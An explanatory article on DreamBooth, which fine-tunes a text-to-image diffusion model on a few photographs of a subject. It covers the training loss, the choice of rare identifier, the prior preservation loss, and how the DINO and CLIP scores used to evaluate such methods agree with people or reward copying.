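# DreamBooth and subject personalisation: teaching an image model a new subject from a few photographs, and what this shows about generalisation

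## What a text-to-image model knows before it sees your photographs

DreamBooth teaches a text-to-image model, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to depict one particular thing from a few photographs. In *DreamBooth* (2022), Ruiz, Li and colleagues at Google Research and Boston University trained such a model for about five minutes on three to five snapshots of a dog, a backpack or a clock, then prompted it for the same dog in a bucket or the same clock in a jungle. The particular thing is called the *subject*, and the category it belongs to, such as dogs or clocks, is its *class*. *Personalisation* means adapting an already trained model to depict a given subject.

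Five minutes is very little training. Whatever else the model needs in order to put that dog in a bucket (how buckets look, how a dog sits in one, where the shadow falls) has to come from its earlier training on captioned pictures from the web. Ruiz and colleagues worked with two models, Google's Imagen and the openly available Stable Diffusion. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from a collection of 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, according to Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*

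### Learning to remove noise

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models, and a diffusion model is at heart a denoiser. To a computer a picture $x$ is a long list of numbers. Training takes such a list, draws a second list of the same length, $\epsilon$, at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (this looks like television static), and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

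Here $t$ measures how far the noising has gone, from 0 to 1, $\alpha_t$ is the amount of picture left in the mixture, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of static. Many recent models use the simple schedule $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, and *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) uses it too. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is three parts picture to one part static, and at $t = 1$ it is all static.

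The network receives the mixture, together with the picture's caption, and outputs an estimate of the clean picture. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t \,\| \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; c) - x \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The noised picture is $\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and $c$ is the caption converted into numbers. The network $\hat{x}_\theta$ ("x-hat, with weights theta") outputs an estimate of the picture, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. The double bars with the two 2s mean that every difference between this estimate and the true picture $x$ is squared and the squares are added up. The factor $w_t$ sets how much an error counts at each noise level. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over captioned pictures, random static and noise levels, with $t$ drawn evenly between 0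 and 1.

Nothing in this formula mentions making a new picture. New pictures come from running the denoiser on static that has no picture underneath. The network outputs an estimate anyway, necessarily a vague one, since almost anything could lie under that much noise. The sampling program mixes the estimate with slightly less static than before, runs the network on the result, and repeats until the noise level reaches zero. Each pass has more to go on than the last. The starting static matters a great deal, and two random starts with the same prompt give very different pictures. (A denoiser that brought the loss to its exact minimum on a finite set of pictures would only ever reproduce those pictures. Why real ones do something else is a question for later.)

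Many papers write the loss differently, but little changes. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, trained the network to output the static $\epsilon$ instead of the picture. Because the mixture $z_t$ is known, an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other, $\hat{x} = (z_t - \sigma_t \hat{\epsilon})/\alpha_t$, and the squared error on the picture is $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t^2$ times the squared error on the static. Newer "flow" models output a velocity, $v = \epsilon - x$. With the simple schedule above, the squared error on the velocity is the squared error on the picture divided by $\sigma_t^2$, so *PixelU* (2026) treats the flow loss as a reweighted version of the clean-picture loss.

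The choice does make some difference in practice, because the formula for $\hat{x}$ just given divides by $\alpha_t$, which is close to zero when the input is nearly all static. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) traces large differences in numerical stability to conversions of this kind. The 2022 loss carries over, with a change of weights, to a current flow model like FLUX.2. It does not carry over to Hunyuan Image 3.0, which builds a picture as a sequence of discrete visual tokens, one after another, as Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad explain in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (2026).

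### How words steer the denoiser

A tokeniser cuts the caption into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. A text encoder then turns these numbers into a list of vectors, the $c$ in the loss. Imagen's encoder is T5-XXL, a large language model trained on text beforehand.

The third stage, cross-attention, happens inside the denoiser, at many of its layers and at every denoising step. Each location in the half-finished picture produces a vector called a query. Each token produces two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and hands each location a weighted average of the values:

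$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, $d$ is the length of a query, and softmax turns scores into weights. If a location scores 2 against one token and 0 against two others, the first token gets about 79% of the weight in that location's average and the others get about 11% each.

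Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Imagen and found that the locations where a bear was forming put most of their weight on the word "bear". They also found the overall layout already in place in the early steps. Then they used the weights as a control. When they changed "lemon cake" to another cake in the prompt but kept the old weights, the new cake appeared in the old arrangement. When they changed the prompt and kept only the starting static, they got an unrelated picture. (The plots are a rough guide to what goes where. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions against reading them as true outlines of objects.)

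Adding "white" to "dog" in a prompt often changes the shape of the dog, which matters a lot for personalisation. The model doesn't store a particular dog between one picture and the next. Each time, it starts from the prompt and random noise and generates a dog that fits both.

### Two refinements: latents and guidance

Running a diffusion model on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an encoder that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, the *latent*, and a decoder that turns the grid back into a picture. Then they froze both and trained the diffusion model on latents alone. Everything above still holds for a *latent diffusion model*, with $x$ now standing for the latent. At a shrinking factor of 8, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32. After two million training steps, the version with factor 8 beat the version trained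 on raw pixels by 38 points of FID, a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real pictures (lower is better). Too much shrinking loses detail, however. Rombach and colleagues warned that the decoder can become a bottleneck in tasks that need fine accuracy, and reproducing the typeface on one particular clock is such a task. Imagen instead generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges it with two further diffusion models.

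The other refinement is *classifier-free guidance*, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the condition at random, in 10 or 20% of cases in their better runs, so that one network learned to denoise both with a condition and without. For a text model, dropping the condition means swapping the caption for an empty one. At drawing time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

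$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference the caption makes to the estimate. With $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary captioned estimate, and a larger $s$ exaggerates the difference.

Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes, with class labels in place of captions. Going from no guidance to their strongest setting ($s = 5$ in this notation) raised the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, from 54 to 260. Each picture looked more like its label. But FID, which is lower when the set as a whole resembles the real range of photographs, rose from 1.8 to 26. Mild guidance can improve both scores. Rombach and colleagues cut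 their text model's FID from 23.3 to 12.6 with $s = 1.5$.

Guidance can't add anything that the caption lacks. Raising the guidance scale $s$ for "a yellow alarm clock" makes the picture match those words more closely, but it doesn't make the clock any more likely to look like yours.

### The class prior and the clock

The caption "a dog" accompanies a huge number of training pictures, including puppies, wolfhounds, and dogs asleep, in snow or seen from behind. Training the network to remove noise from any of them teaches it the range of ways dogs can look. Ruiz and colleagues call this a semantic prior. The *class prior* is what the pretrained model has learned about how members of a class look, move and appear in scenes. It lets the model make a plausible picture of a dog in a place where few people have photographed one.

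The same property makes it hard to generate one particular dog. A longer caption matches fewer pictures, but those pictures rarely all show the same individual object.

Ruiz and colleagues showed this with a yellow alarm clock that has a white face and, besides the usual numerals, one large yellow 3. They tried several descriptions on Imagen and on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and settled on "retro style yellow alarm clock with a white clock face", followed by a phrase that put a yellow number three on the right part of the face. Both models drew retro yellow alarm clocks but struggled to separate the 3 from the ordinary numerals. The setting could also change the clock's appearance, turning the 3 blue when the clock was on blue fabric. Giving DALL-E 2 a picture of the clock instead of a description produced only variations on it. After fine-tuning, the prompt "a [V] clock in the jungle", where [V]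 stands for a rare word tied to the subject during training, produced the clock itself, with its shape, typeface and large 3. This is one clock, judged by eye, in a comparison that the method's inventors set up, but the failure of the descriptions is easy to see.

Models follow long descriptions far better than they did in 2022, but some of the gap remains. In August 2026 Abdoli and colleagues gave four commercial systems the same detailed description of a car-shaped mailbox, including its four black and yellow tyres and the address on its sign. All four got the address right, but only Gemini 3 Pro Image and Hunyuan 3.0 drew something car-shaped. FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. The scoring measured only whether the picture fitted the description, which is an easier test than whether it showed the actual mailbox.

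A better written description may not be enough to reproduce a particular subject. Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, where one model looked at a target picture and sent written corrections, for up to ten rounds, to an image generator that never saw it. The better describer, GPT-5.2, came closest to the target with Google's Gemini 3.1 image model. With GPT-Image-1.5, it used all ten rounds and still missed fine details, and in roughly a third of cases the last picture was worse than the first. Most of the targets were charts and geometric figures, so the result applies only loosely to subjects such as dogs and clocks.

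A detailed caption can preserve much of what a photograph shows. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote exhaustive captions for photographs, and Imagen 4.0 redrew the photographs from the captions alone. The copies were consistently more similar to their originals than to unrelated pictures. This is a weak test of whether captions preserve a subject's identity, because a picture of any yellow alarm clock would be more similar to a photograph of your own yellow alarm clock than a picture of a harbour would.

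A model can already produce some individual subjects by name. It can imitate Van Gogh's style, for example, because its training collection holds about 213,000 pictures of it. Verma and colleagues tried to find how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate a subject. They took sets of 400 names each (celebrities, politicians, artists in classical and modern styles), counted each name's pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 1,000 pictures per name, and looked for the count at which the likeness jumped. That count was between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the domain and the model. They compared different names within one finished model because training a new model for every count would have cost millions, so they had to assume that one face is about as easy to learn as another. They didn't test household objects, but a clock on your shelf has no name in the captions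 and probably no pictures in the collection, so it's hard to see how pretraining alone could have taught the model to produce it on request.

### Training a little more

*Fine-tuning* gets round this by continuing the finished model's training, in small steps, on a small new set of examples. The loss is the one above, and $x$ is now one of your three to five photographs. For each batch, the training program works out which direction of change in the weights $\theta$ would lower the error and moves them slightly that way. Ruiz and colleagues took about 1,000 such steps on a single processor, with a step size of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Stable Diffusion and $10^{-5}$ for Imagen. The same weights produce every other clock, so teaching the model yours risks changing the others, and DreamBooth adds a second term to the loss to protect them.

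A model that could not draw the clock from a careful description can draw it after five minutes of training on a few snapshots, and can put it in a jungle that none of the snapshots show. The jungle must have come from the model's original training pictures, which may have numbered 2.3 billion. It is less clear where the clock came from. Perhaps it was already among the pictures the model could make, and training only attached a word to it. Or perhaps training added something the weights lacked, including the exact curve of the clock's yellow 3. Ruiz and colleagues lean towards the second account when they write of implanting the subject in the model's "output domain", the range of pictures it can produce. However, they explain the new scenes and poses by the class prior, which is what the model already knew about the subject's class.

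## The DreamBooth procedure, step by step

To run DreamBooth, you collect three to five photographs of the subject, pick a rare word to stand for it, give every photograph the same short caption, have the model generate about 1,000 pictures of the subject's class, and fine-tune the model on both sets of pictures at once. The word, the caption and the class pictures all need some care, because the obvious choices work badly.

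### The photographs

Ruiz and colleagues put no conditions on the photographs, which can be casual snapshots with different backgrounds. The number needed depends on the subject. In the *Supplementary Material for DreamBooth*, they compared one to five photographs of a Corgi and of a backpack. Two were enough for the Corgi, the backpack needed at least three, and the likeness scores for both peaked at four.

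Faces are harder for DreamBooth to learn. Ulusan and Kiefer (2025) trained DreamBooth models on ten people in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*. When the models were trained on three photographs or fewer, strangers often thought the generated portraits were accurate, but people who knew the person found them poor likenesses.

They also found that the model learns almost anything in the training photographs as part of the subject. Slight random changes to the photographs' colours, a common way to extend a small training set, showed up in the portraits. When they put a geometric pattern behind the person, the model learned the pattern more than the face. Their settings favoured likeness over flexibility, which probably made this worse, but the results are still a good reason to photograph the subject in several places.

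### Choosing the identifier

The *identifier*, written [V], is the word that stands for the subject in prompts. An ordinary word such as "special" is a poor choice because the model already associates it with other things. Fine-tuning then has to undo the old meaning as well as build the new one, which Ruiz and colleagues found took longer and gave worse results. The old meaning can also survive fine-tuning. If you choose "blue" as the identifier for a grey object, the model will draw grey objects, blue objects and mixtures of the two.

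An invented string such as "xxy5syt00" can bring in unwanted associations, even though presumably nobody has captioned a picture with it. The tokeniser cuts an unfamiliar string into smaller tokens, possibly single letters, which are common and have strong associations for the model. Given a string like this before fine-tuning, the model draws the letters or things connected with them.

The identifier's tokens have to be rare, so Ruiz and colleagues chose tokens from the tokeniser's vocabulary first and then converted them to text. For Imagen, they picked one to three tokens at random from those numbered 5,000 to 10,000, considering only tokens of three characters or fewer, and used the resulting text as the identifier.

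They didn't publish their code, and Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024), in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, complain that the DreamBooth paper doesn't make clear how to measure rarity. Most people have used "sks" instead. It comes from the earliest public implementation, and Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Diffusers library, kept it. A tutorial from Keras, a deep-learning library, uses it with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

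SKS is also the name of a rifle. In *is sks the optimal initializer?*, Hugging Face user nlatina reported guns appearing at random in DreamBooth pictures, though another user had not seen the problem. This evidence is anecdotal, but *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also drops "sks" because of its unwanted associations. You can check any candidate identifier by prompting the model with it before fine-tuning and looking at the images.

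### The caption and the class noun

Every photograph gets the same caption, "a [V] dog". Ruiz and colleagues decided against detailed captions because they take effort to write and vary from writer to writer. But if the dog is on a sofa in the photographs, the caption doesn't mention the sofa, so training can tie the sofa to [V] along with the dog. *Direct Consistency Optimization* avoids this by having another model, LLaVA, describe each photograph in full.

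"Dog" is the *class noun*, the ordinary word for the kind of thing the subject is. The model can already draw dogs before fine-tuning, so with "dog" in the caption, training only has to teach it what this particular dog looks like. It doesn't also have to teach it that [V] is an animal with four legs and fur. The noun also lets the model use its class prior, which is what it learned about dogs in its original training, so it can draw your dog from behind even if none of your photographs shows that view.

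Ruiz and colleagues tested this on a pair of glasses, training a separate model with each caption. With "glasses" as the noun, the model could draw the pair in new settings. With no noun, it took longer to learn and sometimes drew the wrong thing. With "dog" as the noun, it struggled to draw the glasses at all, especially when the prompt described a setting that suited a dog, such as one with a river in the background. Longer training overcame the problem of the wrong noun, but the model then lost the ability to draw dogs.

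### What goes wrong with the photographs alone

With four captioned photographs, you could simply continue the model's original training on them. Ruiz and colleagues tried this and ran into two problems.

One problem is *language drift*, in which the word "dog" loses its general meaning and the prompt "a dog" starts to produce your dog. The term comes from work on language models, where a model fine-tuned for one task gradually loses its wider command of language. Drift happens here because "[V]" and "dog" always appear together in the captions, so the data gives no basis for linking the white streak on your dog's face to one word rather than the other.

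A toy version with two adjustable numbers shows what happens. Let 0 be the amount of white on an average dog's face and 1 the amount on yours. The word "dog" contributes $u$ and the identifier contributes $v$, and both start at 0. The prompt "a [V] dog" gives $u + v$, and "a dog" gives $u$ alone. Training on the photographs lowers

$$(u + v - 1)^2$$

Each step changes $u$ and $v$ by the same amount, so they end at $u = v = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The prompt "a [V] dog" then gives 1, which is correct, but "a dog" gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so every dog the model draws has moved halfway towards your dog.

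The other problem is reduced diversity, where the subject keeps the poses and surroundings of its photographs. In the tests, a dog photographed lying on fabric usually appeared on similar fabric in the new pictures, even when the prompt gave a different setting.

### The class pictures and the full loss

DreamBooth's answer to both problems is the *prior preservation loss*, a second training term that keeps the model drawing varied members of the class. Before training, the untouched model generates about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog", each from different static. Then training lowers this loss, which extends the one from the previous section:

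$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w_t \,\| \hat{x}_\theta(z_t, c) - x \|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, w_{t'} \,\| \hat{x}_\theta(z'_{t'}, c') - x' \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

The part before the plus sign is the subject term, where $x$ is one of your photographs, $z_t$ is that photograph mixed with static, and $c$ is the caption "a [V] dog" converted into numbers. The part after the plus sign is the class term. It has the same form, but $x'$ is one of the class pictures and $c'$ is the caption "a dog". The class picture is mixed with its own static at its own noise level $t'$ to give $z'_{t'}$.

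$\lambda$ sets the weight of the class term. At $\lambda = 0$ the model trains on the photographs alone, and at $\lambda = 1$, the value Ruiz and colleagues used, an error on a class picture counts as much as an error on a photograph.

In the toy version the loss becomes $(u + v - 1)^2 + \lambda u^2$. For any $\lambda > 0$ its only minimum is $u = 0$, $v = 1$, so the identifier accounts for the whole difference and "dog" goes back to meaning an average dog. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the last of the drift takes about eight times as long to fade as with $\lambda = 1$. A real training run stops after a fixed number of steps, so if $\lambda$ is small it may end before the drift is gone.

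The class term counters language drift directly by training the model to keep drawing varied dogs for "a dog". Its effect on diversity is less direct, because none of the class pictures has [V] in its caption. But the prompt "a [V] dog" also contains the word "dog" and runs through the same weights, so the subject can take on running, sleeping and sitting poses as long as "dog" still covers them. Ruiz and colleagues found a wider range of poses with the class term than without it, and the subject still looked like itself.

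Ulusan and Kiefer tried using real photographs as the class pictures instead of the model's own output. Their subjects were people, and they used two sets of photographs from Flickr. After a few steps the model could no longer properly draw "a man" or "a woman", and training then either produced deformed objects or severely overfitted the subject's photographs. They blame a mismatch between the Flickr photographs, with their particular cropping and camera angles, and what the model had already learned about how a man looks. They judged the results by eye, and they say that a fast learning rate made the problem worse.

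### One training step

Suppose you have four photographs of your dog. At each training step, the program takes one of them, say your dog on a sofa, and one class picture, say a spaniel on a beach.

For the subject term, the program adds noise to the photograph. At $t = 0.4$, with the simple schedule from the previous section, the mixture is 60% photograph, so the outline of the dog is visible but the finer markings are not. The denoiser receives this mixture with the caption "a [V] dog". Early in training it fills in the face of an ordinary dog, without the white streak, so the squared error is large where the streak should be. The weight update makes a streak slightly more likely for this caption. At a noise level near 1, almost nothing of the photograph is visible, so the error comes mostly from the layout, and the update makes a dog on a sofa more likely.

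For the class term, the program adds static to the spaniel picture and uses the caption "a dog". At the start of training this term does very little on average, because the model made the picture itself and already predicts such pictures about as well as it can. Once the subject term starts to move the meaning of "dog" towards your dog, the model's estimate of the spaniel begins to show your dog's features. The spaniel doesn't have them, so the error rises and the correction moves the weights back. This correction gets stronger as the meaning of "dog" drifts further.

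The program adds the two errors, with $\lambda$ as the weight on the class term, and makes a single small change to the weights.

Over 1,000 steps, the model trains on each of the four photographs about 250 times, with new static and a new noise level each time. If there are 1,000 class pictures, it trains on each about once. The repetition lets the model learn the details of your dog, while no class picture comes up often enough for the model to learn it in the same way.

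### Settings

Ruiz and colleagues train for about 1,000 steps at the learning rates given earlier, which takes about five minutes. In the first version of their paper, they reported 15 minutes and described the training as 200 passes through the photographs, with 200 class pictures for each photograph.

The public recipes are lighter. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives a command with 800 steps and 200 class pictures. Hugging Face's DreamBooth guide makes the class term optional, and its basic command trains for 400 steps without it. With four photographs and one photograph a step, the recipes compare like this:

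| Recipe | Steps | Class pictures | Uses of each photograph | Uses of each class picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 250 | 1 |
| Hugging Face, with class term | 800 | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| Hugging Face, basic command | 400 | none | 100 | – |

Training changes the weights very little. Hugging Face's script uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Over 800 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, each weight moves by at most about 0.004.

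The best number of training steps varies with the subject. Zeng and colleagues got their best DreamBooth results between 400 and 800 steps, and too much training left colour artefacts in the pictures. Ulusan and Kiefer needed 3,000 to 6,000 steps for faces on a larger model.

### Which parts of the model change

Ruiz and colleagues trained every layer of the denoiser because this gave the best likeness, although freezing some layers would have been a natural way to protect the model's other abilities. The trained layers include the cross-attention layers, which take in the caption, so language drift can happen even if the text encoder stays fixed. The denoiser learns to respond differently to the same vector for "dog".

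In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a type of network called a U-Net. The image decoder stays fixed, and training the text encoder is optional. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training both the U-Net and the text encoder as typical. Hugging Face recommends training the text encoder if you have enough memory (at least 24 GB), especially for faces. The models that enlarge Imagen's images also need some fine-tuning. Later methods such as LoRA train far fewer numbers.

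### How well the class term protects the model

Zeng and colleagues found that generating 1,000 class pictures can take longer than the training itself. On some subjects the class term also made pictures of ordinary class members blurrier and less realistic. They dropped the class term, trained a new word for about 100 steps, and then fine-tuned the denoiser for 200 to 400 steps. This scored higher than DreamBooth on their measures of likeness. But they chose the saved model to score by how closely its pictures matched the training photographs, which doesn't test for language drift.

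Like *Direct Consistency Optimization* and Zeng and colleagues, *ReGain* (2026) changes the original recipe. It looks at what happens when people personalise a model on generated pictures, and it leaves the class term out of its main runs. In a test on one dog, adding the term didn't remove the fault the paper was studying.

A bigger limitation is that the class term only covers the subject's class. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) trained ten DreamBooth models with the class term, each on five pictures of a subject such as a lamp, a cat or a lighthouse. They then used each model as a classifier by adding static to a photograph, having the model remove it under each possible label, and choosing the label that gave the smallest error. Average accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten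 categories, fell from 81.6% to 75.9%. On other sets, accuracy for some categories fell by more than 50 percentage points, and the models misclassified vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops.

Laria and colleagues reduced this damage by changing the class term. They compared the model's output on a noisy class picture with the original model's output on the same picture, rather than with the static that had been added to it. With this change, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 80.6%, and the likeness to the subject was no worse. The original model's output is probably a steadier target because it is close to an average over all the pictures that could lie under the static, while a single class picture is only one of them.

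## How success is measured, and what the original experiments found

You can check pictures of one clock by eye, but comparing two methods takes many subjects, the same prompts for each, and a way to score thousands of pictures. The DreamBooth paper introduced a test set and three metrics that many papers still use.

### The test set

The set has 30 subjects, of which 21 are objects, such as backpacks, sunglasses and stuffed animals, and nine are pets. Each subject has 25 prompts. For an object, 20 prompts put it somewhere new, such as a jungle or a cobblestone street, and five change the object itself, such as its colour. For a pet, ten prompts put it somewhere new, ten add clothes or accessories, and five change the animal itself. The method under test makes four pictures for each prompt, so a full test produces 30 × 25 × 4 = 3,000 pictures.

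Thirty subjects is a small number, but DreamBooth needs a separate training run for each one. At five minutes a run, training takes two and a half hours, not counting the time to generate images.

### Three scores

Ruiz and colleagues used two scores, DINO and CLIP-I, to measure *subject fidelity*, which is how closely the generated subject matches the one in the photographs. They used a third, CLIP-T, to measure *prompt fidelity*, which is how well the picture matches the text.

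All three rely on an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar pictures get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a subject with $K$ real photographs $r_j$ and $N$ generated pictures $g_i$, and with $f$ as the encoder, the subject fidelity score is the average over all pairs:

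$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{f(g_i)\cdot f(r_j)}{\|f(g_i)\|\,\|f(r_j)\|}$$

DINO and CLIP-I use this same formula with different encoders. OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. Two different yellow clocks could easily have the same caption, so CLIP's training did little to separate their vectors. DINO learned without captions, by matching altered copies of the same picture and telling them apart from other pictures, so its training did more to separate two such clocks. Ruiz and colleagues preferred DINO for this reason.

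CLIP-T compares the generated picture with the prompt. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a vector that can be compared directly with the picture's vector.

| | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the subject | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |

Real photographs of the same subject score below 1 when compared with each other, because the angle, light and background change. Ruiz and colleagues treated these scores as an upper bound for any method. Similarities between a picture and a text run much lower than those between two pictures, so a CLIP-T of 0.3 is not necessarily poor, and only the differences between methods mean much.

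Ruiz and colleagues ran a user study to find out how large a difference matters to people, comparing DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, a rival method that learns only a new word. They gave 72 people 25 questions each. Some questions showed the real photographs and one picture from each method, and asked which picture better reproduced the subject's identity, ignoring any hats or outfits. Others asked which picture better fitted the prompt. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. DreamBooth won clearly on both counts, and the researchers concluded that gaps of about 0.1 in DINO and 0.05 in CLIP-T are large enough for people to notice.

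### What each part of the method contributes

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method and measures the effect. In one ablation, Ruiz and colleagues trained Imagen on five subjects using the correct class noun, a randomly chosen wrong noun, or no noun.

| Caption | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class noun | 0.744 | 0.853 |
| Wrong class noun | 0.454 | 0.728 |
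| No class noun | 0.303 | 0.607 |

When the noun for a backpack was "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical. Leaving the noun out was even worse, scoring only 0.303, although the wrong noun had seemed to do more harm in the test on the pair of glasses. In the test described next, pictures of ordinary class members scored 0.493 against the subject, so the model without a noun was probably often drawing the wrong kind of thing. This comparison is rough because the two tests did not use exactly the same subjects.

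The other ablation tested the prior preservation loss, or class term. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on 15 subjects with and without it. To measure language drift, they prompted for ordinary members of the class ("a dog") and used the DINO encoder to compute how similar the results were to the real photographs of the subject. Higher similarity means more drift. To measure diversity, they compared pictures of the same subject made from the same prompt using LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look.

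| | Without the class term | With the class term |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of "a [V] dog" pictures to the subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Similarity of "a dog" pictures to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Diversity | 0.371 | 0.391 |

Without the class term, the prompt "a dog" gives pictures almost as similar to your dog as "a [V] dog" does. The gap in similarity is only 0.048, compared with 0.191 with the class term. The table has no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the class term prevents all of the drift or only most of it.

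The gain in diversity is small, and CLIP-T hardly changes (0.306 without the term, 0.308 with it). The DINO score for subject fidelity falls by 0.028, which Ruiz and colleagues describe as a slight loss. Some of that fall may not reflect worse fidelity, because DINO compares whole pictures, and a dog shown in more varied poses and places will score lower even if its face is just as accurate.

The finding that four photographs work best needs more caution. It comes from only two subjects, the Corgi and the backpack, with 40 pictures per model. The *Supplementary Material for DreamBooth* reports the results in two tables, one for DINO and one for CLIP-T, and at least one contains a mistake. The same five numbers, rising from 0.798 with one photograph to 0.876 with four, appear as both the Corgi's DINO scores and the backpack's CLIP-T scores. The CLIP-T values are more than twice the 0.306 in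 the main paper, so that table probably reports a different metric.

Every row peaks at four photographs, whichever labels are right. But the drop from four to five is only about 0.01, too small to show that a fifth photograph makes the results worse. The finding that a dog needs fewer photographs than a backpack comes mainly from looking at the pictures.

### How well the scores agree with people

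Ruiz and colleagues also compared their scores with people's preferences in the user study. The correlation was 0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP-I, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, so DINO accounts for about 10% of the variation in people's preferences. The p-value they report, about $10^{-29}$, means that the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is strong.

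Peng, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran a larger check in *DreamBench++*. They collected 150 reference images with nine prompts each and ran seven personalisation methods on them. Seven trained annotators rated the results from 0 to 4 for likeness and for fit to the prompt. How well DINO agreed with the annotators depended heavily on the method. The correlation was 0.55 for pictures from DreamBooth, not far below the 0.65 between one annotator and another, but –0.04 for pictures from IP-Adapter-Plus, which takes the subject's photograph as an input instead of training on it.

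Peng and colleagues found that DINO gives high scores to pictures with the right overall shape and colour, and little weight to texture and facial features. Most IP-Adapter-Plus pictures probably have the right shape and colour, in which case DINO can't separate the good ones from the bad.

This can put methods in the wrong order. On a scale from 0 to 1 for likeness, the annotators gave 0.571 to a version of DreamBooth that trains with LoRA (a small add-on to the weights) and 0.513 to BLIP-Diffusion, another method that takes the photograph as input. BLIP-Diffusion scored higher on DINO, with 0.649 against 0.628, and also on CLIP-I.

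These scores are unreliable partly because the background affects them. Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, had three annotators rate 200 generated pictures for likeness. The ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with ordinary DINO scores and 0.37 with CLIP-I. Cutting the subject out of its background before computing the DINO score raised the correlation to 0.60, higher than for any other measure they tried, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.49. The sample is small, and they went on to use this masked score in their own training method, but the improvement is large.

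### Scores that reward copying

A program that ignored the prompt and returned one of the subject's own photographs would have a DINO score of at least 0.774, the score for real photographs, far above DreamBooth's 0.696. If 0.774 is the average over pairs of different photographs, the program would score even higher, because the returned photograph would also be compared with itself, scoring 1. With four photographs per subject, the program's score would be (1 + 3 × 0.774)/4, or about 0.83, so the score for real photographs is not an upper bound.

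Some actual systems have passed it. On the DreamBooth test set, Peng and colleagues measured a DINO score of 0.846 for IP-Adapter-Plus and 0.678 for DreamBooth. Their DreamBooth score is close to the original 0.668, so the two sets of scores seem comparable. IP-Adapter-Plus followed prompts less well than DreamBooth, with a CLIP-T of 0.272 against 0.301.

Huang and colleagues reached 0.861 by using reinforcement learning to raise the score of UNO, a model that takes reference photographs as input. The model drew 12 pictures for each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Half of the reward was likeness, measured with DINO, and half was HPS-v3, a score that predicts which pictures people will prefer for a given prompt.

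DINO rose from 0.760 to 0.861, but CLIP-T fell from 0.304 to 0.235 and HPS-v3 fell from 7.87 to 4.12. The model had learned to match the reference picture at the expense of the prompt, even though half of its reward depended on the prompt. With a revised reward that favoured pictures matching both the reference and the prompt, DINO reached 0.812 while CLIP-T stayed at 0.301. People also preferred the revised model's likeness over the original model's, by 54% to 21%. A DINO score above 0.774 is therefore a reason to check CLIP-T, though it doesn't prove copying.

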